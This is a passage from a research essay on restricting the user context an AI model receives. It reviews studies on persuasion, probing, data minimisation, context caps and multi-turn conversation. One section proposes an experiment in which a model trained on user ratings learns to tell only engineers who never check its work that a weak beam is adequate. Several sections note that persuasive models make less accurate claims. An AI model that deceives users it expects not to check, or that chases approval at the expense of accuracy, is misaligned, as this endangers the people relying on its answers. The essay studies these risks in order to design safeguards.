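| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 points |
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 points |
| Second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 points |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 points |
| Personal information | 0.43 points |

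The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the most persuasive settings tended to make those claims less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A technical assistant could likewise overwhelm an engineer with plausible claims without knowing who the engineer was.

Even the models without personalisation had some information about the user, because they read what the person wrote during the conversation. The 200-word message is a better test of how well a model persuades when it has no information about its reader. Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points, about two-thirds as much as its conversations did. The conversations may have moved opinion more partly because the model adapted to the person's replies, which a one-request episode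 would prevent, and partly because they contained more argument.

Two experiments on donations also found modest effects. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people six charity appeals and let them divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some appeals were generic, some fitted the reader's age group, sex, politics and religiosity, and some fitted a different kind of person. These traits defined 24 groups, so knowing a reader's group provides at most 4.6 bits of information. Accurate tailoring increased donations in one experiment, with 642 people, and false tailoring reduced them in the other, with 658. The reduction suggests that replacing a user's true details with false ones might hinder a manipulative model, whereas redacting the details would only remove the benefit of tailoring.

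These studies measure average effects, which can hide a large effect on a few people. If personal information added 21.5 points for 2% of participants and nothing for the rest, the average would still be 0.43 points. Hackenburg and colleagues report no such pattern, but their average doesn't rule it out. The small gains from personalised persuasion are therefore compatible with the targeting that Williams and colleagues found. They are good evidence that withholding personal details would do little to reduce mass persuasion, but weak evidence about the safety of the most vulnerable users.

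### Reading a model's picture of its user

A model's behaviour shows only some of what it has inferred about its user. Researchers can also use a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a trait from the model's internal activations. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) trained such probes on Llama 2 Chat 13B, using synthetic conversations in which the user's age, gender, education or economic status was known. The probes were right 94 to 98% of the time when the researchers first asked the model about the user.

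*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the task with a program that only counted words and short runs of characters. The program scored 92 to 98%, statistically indistinguishable from the probes on all four traits. The role-played users had written in ways that revealed their traits, so a probe could succeed by detecting their wording. The model may still form a representation of its user, but the probes' accuracy doesn't prove that it does.

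*It's How You Ask* (2026) varied whether prompts used wording associated with women or with men, and separately varied the name at the end. Probes detected the kind of wording more than 97% of the time, but the gender of the name at most 72% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. The wording changed the models' answers, but the names didn't. In that test, a filter that removed only names would have made no difference to the answers, whereas paraphrasing the prompts might have.

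Stripped requests would make better test material for probes than the original synthetic conversations. If word counts no longer reveal a trait but a probe still does, the model has picked up something the filter missed. A probe that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because another probe might still find the trait.

### An experiment on a technical system

All these experiments used general chat models, mostly for personal advice, politics or charity. None tested a domain-restricted system or set a budget in bits. Many of the models are much less capable than current ones, which may make better use of the same details about a user.

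A direct test could adapt the method of Williams and colleagues to beam checks. Simulated engineers would submit designs, some of them too weak, and rate the model's answers. Of these engineers, 98% would check each answer with an independent calculation and give a low rating to any error, while the other 2% would check nothing and rate any reassuring answer highly. The model could then get higher ratings by telling only the second group that a weak beam was adequate.

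The researchers would train a separate copy of the model on each version of the requests:

| Version of the request | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Original message | How much targeting occurs without limits |
| Message with personal facts removed | Whether style is a sufficient cue |
| Restatement of the task alone | Whether removing style as well helps |
| 19-bit beam form | Whether the beam itself is a sufficient cue |
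| Beam form plus unrelated text | Whether length alone changes behaviour |
| Message with false personal facts | Whether misleading the model works better than withholding facts |

The main measurement would be how often the model approves a weak beam for each group of engineers. The difference between the groups would measure targeting, and the rate among engineers who check would measure deception that doesn't depend on who the user is. If the true rates were 5% and 1%, a test with about 280 weak beams from each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

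The researchers should also vary the cue that distinguishes the engineers who don't check. In some runs, these engineers would say that they work alone. In others, the only cue would be a more hesitant writing style, and in a third set it would be that their beams are smaller on average. The form removes the remark and the hesitant style but keeps the beam size. Targeting based on beam size would therefore show that a small budget had failed, even though the form contained no personal question.

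Each test should include both a general model and one trained only on technical material. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument suggests that the technical model would be worse at deceiving its judges. But a model doesn't need to understand people to learn that reassuring answers earn higher ratings on requests with small beams. If the technical model also learned to target users, the developer would have to stop basing the reward on those users' ratings.

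The researchers could also give the stripped requests to a model that had already learned from full messages to target users. If the model then approved weak beams for nobody, the limits would be a useful safeguard against a fault it had learned in training, but if it approved them for everyone, the limits would have spread the harm from 2% of engineers to all of them.

Tests with simulated engineers can't show whether real engineers would notice the errors. To find out, the researchers could ask practising engineers to review answers about invented designs. Half the answers would come from a model that had read the reviewer's own messages, and half from one that had received only the form. The researchers would then count how many planted faults the engineers caught in each half.

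## What the limits cost in capability

Limits on context may make a model safer, but they can also make it less capable. Shah's objection to forbidding human models applies here, since people will switch to a less restricted system if the loss in capability is large. How much is lost depends on what is removed. Removing a client's name seldom changes the answer to a technical question, but cutting off half of a specification usually does.

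### Searching for the fewest details a request needs

Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, measured how many personal details a model can do without. GPT-4o first marks the personal details in a request, such as names, places and dates. Software can keep each one, abstract it or redact it, so a request with three details has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible versions. The search for the most private version that still works has four steps:

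1. The software redacts and then abstracts each detail on its own, leaving the others alone. If the answer gets worse both times, it keeps that detail.
2. It builds the most private version these tests allow and sends it to the model.
3. If the answer fails a quality check, the software creates new versions, each with one detail a step less private, such as "a British city" instead of a placeholder.
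4. A small model ranks the untried versions by privacy. The software tries the most private one next, and returns the first version that passes.

Details need to be tested together as well as separately, because two of them can supply the same information. Suppose the engineer in Leeds asks for the wind load on a sign and mentions both Leeds and West Yorkshire. Redacting either place alone does no harm, since the other still shows which wind speeds apply. With both redacted, the model lacks the sign's location and its answer fails. The software might then find that "a county in northern England" is precise enough for an estimate.

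For everyday requests, GPT-4o checks quality by judging whether the model's answer to the stripped version, after the software has put the details back, is worse than its answer to the original. For exam questions in medicine and law, the model has to answer the stripped version correctly in all five attempts.

The table gives results for six of the nine models tested. The first three columns of figures are for everyday requests and the last is for exam questions.

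| Model | Redacted | Abstracted | Kept | Redacted (exams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% | 97.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 9.9% | 7.6% | 98.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% | 91.7% |
| Exaone Deep 32B | 60.4% | 17.4% | 22.2% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% | 32.1% |

The strongest models generally needed the fewest details, although Exaone needed more than a much smaller Qwen model. The smallest model's poor result may be partly due to confusion over placeholders, because a model that mishandles a placeholder fails the check even if the hidden detail was irrelevant.

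### How far to trust the percentages

The 533 test requests were not typical. The everyday ones all contained at least three kinds of personal detail and a clear task, and Zhou and colleagues left out requests that were mostly code. They kept an exam question only if all nine models had answered the full version correctly in all five runs. The results therefore show how redaction affects performance on questions that are easy for models. A hard diagnosis might depend on a detail that an easy one doesn't need. GPT-4o may also have failed to detect small losses in quality, especially in long answers.

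The percentages count details rather than bits of information, so the 5.7% that GPT-5 needed could include the most identifying facts. The ranking of versions by privacy is also partly a matter of opinion. In more than half of the comparisons judged by five people, fewer than four of the five agreed. The ranking model matched the human verdict 71% of the time.

An operator can't protect a user from the restricted model by running this search on it. The model has to answer the original request to give the judge an answer to compare against, and it then reads a series of stripped versions. The search would have to run on a separate, trusted model, which may need different details than the restricted model does.

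Asking a model which details to remove takes less compute than searching for them. Zhou and colleagues tried this with all nine models and compared their choices with the versions the search had found for GPT-5. The models mostly disclosed too much, and nearly always did on the medical questions. They tended to abstract details they could have redacted. Letting a model request details as it needs them, as Google planned to let websites do, might fail in the same way, because the model may request more than the task requires.

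On everyday requests, the models sometimes hid more than the search did and still passed the quality check. The search therefore doesn't always find the true minimum, so operators may be able to remove more than these figures suggest.

### Stronger models need less and infer more

These results may be weaker evidence for strict stripping in the most capable systems than they seem. A model can pass the quality check because the task didn't need the missing detail, or because it inferred that detail from the rest of the request. In the second case, quality didn't drop because the redaction failed to hide the detail.

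To test for this, Zhou and colleagues had two other models, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, guess the hidden details. They recovered 3 to 8% of the redacted details and 6 to 15% of the abstracted ones, depending on the source of the requests. On one set of chats, their success at guessing the writer's occupation fell from 85% to 8%.

Both attackers were weaker than GPT-5, so the test doesn't show what GPT-5 could infer. A newer model may work with fewer details, and may also recover more of the hidden ones. If it can do both, the operator can remove more details with little loss of capability, and may have to do so to get the same protection.

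### Rewording can make documents harder to find

Stripping can also weaken a system that searches for documents, because the search may depend on the wording of the request. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) took 750 questions that each required combining several facts and rewrote each one as a list of short conversational remarks containing the same information.

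BM25, a standard keyword search, found 45.6% of the relevant passages in its top five results with the original questions and 18.6% with the lists. The score for the final answers fell by 11.7 points out of 100. It fell by only 1.4 to 2.8 points with three other search methods, which first had a language model extract names or keywords from the question.

A paraphrase written for privacy could cause the same problem, although these rewrites weren't meant to hide anyone's identity. The operator could reduce the problem by extracting technical keywords from the stripped request and searching with those. Removing the writer's style could also change the request's meaning.

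### What a shorter window loses

Length caps and sliding windows remove text regardless of its content. One way to estimate the loss is to measure how much one block of text helps a reader predict the next. In *L²M*, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) did this with books published before 1919 and Wikipedia articles. They used Llama 3.1 405B to calculate the probability of the second block with and without the first. The average difference between the logarithms of these probabilities estimates the mutual information between the blocks.

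If a text of L tokens is divided into two halves, X and Y, the result follows a power law:

I(X;Y) ∝ L^β

The exponent β describes how fast the information shared between two halves of a text grows with their length, where 0 means no growth and 1 means growth in proportion to length. Earlier researchers' estimates of β ranged from about 0.5 to 0.95. When Chen and colleagues divided texts unequally, their fitted exponents ranged from about 0.6 to 0.83, and they think their methods underestimate the true values.

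Suppose a model reads a window of 4,000 tokens and then the next 4,000. If the operator halves both lengths, the information the two windows share falls by a factor of 2^β, so 56 to 66% of it remains for β between 0.6 and 0.83. Cutting both lengths to an eighth leaves 18 to 29%. The loss is less than proportional to the cut, but under this law extra text never stops helping. Scheibner and colleagues likewise found no plateau in the entropy of web text.

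For a context budget, some of that loss is desirable, because earlier text helps to predict later text partly by revealing the author's style and circumstances. The law doesn't separate this effect from that of the technical content. It also describes average prose, so it can't predict the loss on a particular task. A beam check, for example, may or may not need a load given 4,000 tokens earlier.

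The same law limits how small a model's memory can be. Chen and colleagues prove that the stored state must grow at least as fast as L^β for the model to capture everything the two halves share, because a state can't hold more information than its size allows. At the exponents above, doubling the length requires a state about 1.5 to 1.8 times as large.

An ordinary transformer's cache grows fast enough as the text gets longer, but developers have to build a larger recurrent model to handle longer texts. In one test on books, a Mamba model with 790 million parameters did better than a GPT-2 model with 355 million early in each 4,096-token text, but the two were about equal later on. A state that grows fast enough doesn't guarantee good results, but an operator who fixes the state at a few thousand bits to protect users also limits the length of text the model can handle well.

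### When less context helps

A longer context can make a model worse. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, gave a small reasoning model a list of 64 unrelated multiplications, such as a three-digit number times a two-digit one. When the model worked through the list without interruption, it got 46.9% right overall and less than 5% of the last few.

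The researchers then cut off the model's working every 2,048 tokens and had it continue from the original list of problems and at most 256 tokens of carried text. Copying the last 256 tokens raised the score to 74.0%. Summaries by a model trained to write them raised it to 82.2%, and a fixed statement of which problems were done raised it to 87.5%. The limit helped because the discarded text was only a distraction.

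Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) found in *The Markovian Thinker* that harder reasoning can also work despite such cuts. Their model thinks in chunks of 8,000 tokens. At the end of each chunk, software deletes everything except the request, about 100 tokens from the start of the reasoning and the last 4,000 tokens. The model rereads those and writes up to 4,000 more. Five chunks therefore allow 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens of thought.

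A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way matched or beat the same model trained to think for 24,000 tokens without a break. The tests included competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and programming problems. Its mathematics scores kept improving when it had far more than 24,000 tokens to think, while the other model's levelled off. Scores were slightly lower with chunks of 4,000 tokens than with chunks of 8,000, and clearly lower with chunks of 2,000.

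The method also reduces the computing power needed for training. The researchers estimate that training a model to produce about 96,000 tokens of reasoning would take 7 months on one H100 chip, compared with 27 months without the cuts.

This kind of limit does little to hide the user, because every chunk repeats the whole request and only the model's own reasoning gets shorter. But the experiment shows that a system can still think at length about a tightly capped request without a large context.

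### What the model has to carry forward

Short chunks work only if the carried text contains what the next step needs. Aghajohari and colleagues tested two larger models on crosswords, where the solver has to remember every word already in the grid. Chunking made little difference on 7 × 7 puzzles, but scores fell on 14 × 14 puzzles. They note that the approach could never work for finding facts in a long document, because any part might matter.

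A summary can preserve an early result that a copy of the latest text would lose. In *Reasoning Cache*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model reason for up to 16,000 tokens, summarise its attempt in a paragraph or two, and start again from the summary. With training, its score on a mathematics competition rose from 40% to nearly 70% as its total token allowance grew from 16,000 to 512,000.

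Cao and Xie used shorter chunks of about 4,000 tokens and summaries of at most 512. They compared uninterrupted reasoning with reasoning that used untrained and trained summarisers, allowing 32,000 tokens in total. The results below are for a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Task | No cuts | Untrained summaries | Trained summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME mathematics competition | 53.4% | 59.6% | 61.1% |
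| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 48.1% | 51.5% | 54.6% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 37.5% | 34.0% | 41.6% |
| Futoshiki (number grids) | 45.2% | 34.2% | 46.1% |

Untrained summaries improved results in mathematics but lowered the Futoshiki score by 11 points. Copying the end of the reasoning had a similar weakness on Sokoban, because the copied text often left out where the goals were. In *Reasoning Cache*, the model sometimes wrongly concluded that a Futoshiki puzzle had no solution, and the summary carried this error into later attempts.

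Making the summaries very short lowered the solver's score. In a related test on the same mathematics problems, Cao and Xie trained one summariser only to stay within its limit. Its typical summary was 139 tokens, and the solver scored 48.1%, worse than reasoning without cuts. With the fully trained summariser, the typical summary was 419 tokens and the solver scored 59.3%.

That training rewards a summary if the solver's predictions after reading it resemble its predictions after reading the full text. In these experiments, the text was the solver's own work on a puzzle. On chats, the same reward, like other training for compaction, would favour keeping facts about the user, so an operator would have to remove those facts before the summariser reads the chat.

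### One complete request or several partial ones

The one-request rule prevents the user from correcting or adding to a question within an episode. If the user can state the whole task at once, this is often an advantage. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing functions, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems. They gave each model the same instructions in three ways:

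- as one complete request
- as a list of fragments in a single message
- as one fragment per turn, with a simulated user who revealed the next fragment after each reply

One arithmetic problem is to work out how long Jay will take to collect 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the conversation, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and later gives the target, how fast he makes snowballs and how fast they melt.

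Models scored on average 39% lower in the conversations than with complete requests. GPT-4.1 fell from 96.6% to 72.6% on writing functions and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries. When given the fragments as a list, models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

The models could usually still do the task, but less reliably. Scores in a model's best runs fell by 16%, while the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that models often answered too early, made assumptions about missing information and then relied on their own earlier mistakes. In a smaller test with two models, splitting the instructions over just two turns was enough to make them less reliable.

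The penalty is probably smaller for some newer models, at least on some tasks. Handa and Azad compared asking a complete question at once with spreading it over several turns, with the software searching for documents at every turn. Across ten models, spreading the question out lowered the answer score by 11.7% on average. Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7 points out of 100, although its answers varied nearly twice as much between runs. GPT-5.6 Luna, the highest scorer, lost 5.4 points. The tasks also differed from those of Laban and colleagues, so comparing the two studies' averages doesn't show how much models have improved.

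### Questions the user didn't know to answer

These experiments favour single requests partly because the simulated users knew everything the task required, which real users often don't. The engineer might not say whether the load acts on the beam's top flange, where it can make sideways buckling more likely. A good assistant would ask about this in a conversation, but in a one-request episode it has to guess, give an answer for each case, or return a list of what is missing.

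The last option, in which the engineer adds the missing fact to the original request and sends it all as a new episode, may work better than it sounds. Laban and colleagues tested something similar with GPT-4o on four of the tasks. The model scored 59.1% in ordinary conversations, where the user gave the request in fragments. Repeating all the fragments at the end of the conversation raised the score to 76.6%. Giving the same list to the model in a new conversation produced 90.9%, so the old conversation evidently hurt performance overall once the user had stated everything.

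Starting fresh takes the user extra time, and it can't replace a conversation in which the user is still deciding what to ask for. An architect may not know that a column is in the wrong place until they see it in a draft, and a patient may not know that last month's rash is related to today's sore knee. The simulated users had fixed goals, so the tests don't measure how much conversation helps users who are still working out what they want.

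An operator could let a separate, trusted model hold the conversation and send the restricted model only the finished request. This preserves most of the benefit, but the trusted model needs enough subject knowledge to ask the right questions. For routine work, a form with a field for the position of the load can do the same job.

### Costs by type of task

How much the limits reduce capability depends on whether a task is self-contained. A theorem in Lean includes every condition it needs, apart from the definitions in a shared library. A bug in a large program may depend on a function in another file, so a cap that excludes this file can make the repair impossible. The programming tests above used short, self-contained problems, so they provide little evidence about such repairs.

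The loss in capability varies most in medical advice. A name rarely affects a diagnosis, but age, medicines, occupation and recent travel can matter, and together they may identify the patient. The exam questions already included the relevant facts, which a patient's own message might lack.

In the table, "inferred" means that none of the studies named so far measured how the limits affect capability on that task, so the verdict is based only on how the task works.

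| Task | Removing personal details | Short context | One request per episode | Fixed form or formal language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Cheap (inferred): the proof doesn't depend on who wants it. | Probably cheap: Aghajohari and colleagues found no loss on competition mathematics with 8,000-token chunks, but didn't test formal proof. | Cheap: AlphaProof receives one statement per episode. | Cheap for users who write Lean. Others risk translation errors. |
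| Code repair | Probably cheap (inferred), if the filter leaves the code working. Zhou and colleagues excluded requests that were mostly code. | Ruinous if the cap excludes a file the repair depends on (inferred). | Cheap if the request is complete: Laban and colleagues found higher scores than in conversations, but for writing new functions. | Ruinous for most repairs if the form has only fixed options (inferred). |
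| Engineering design | Cheap for routine calculations (inferred), though some need an approximate location. | Cheap for one beam, potentially ruinous for a whole building (inferred). | Cheap for a defined calculation, costly while the requirements are still changing (inferred). | Cheap for standard parts, ruinous for a new kind of design (inferred). |
| Medical advice | Cheap on easy exam questions: in tests by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5 did without 97.1% of details in medical and legal questions. Costly if the details affect a real patient's diagnosis (inferred). | Costly if the patient's history matters (inferred). | Potentially ruinous if the patient doesn't know which symptoms to mention (inferred). | Cheap for routine checks, potentially ruinous for unusual symptoms (inferred). |
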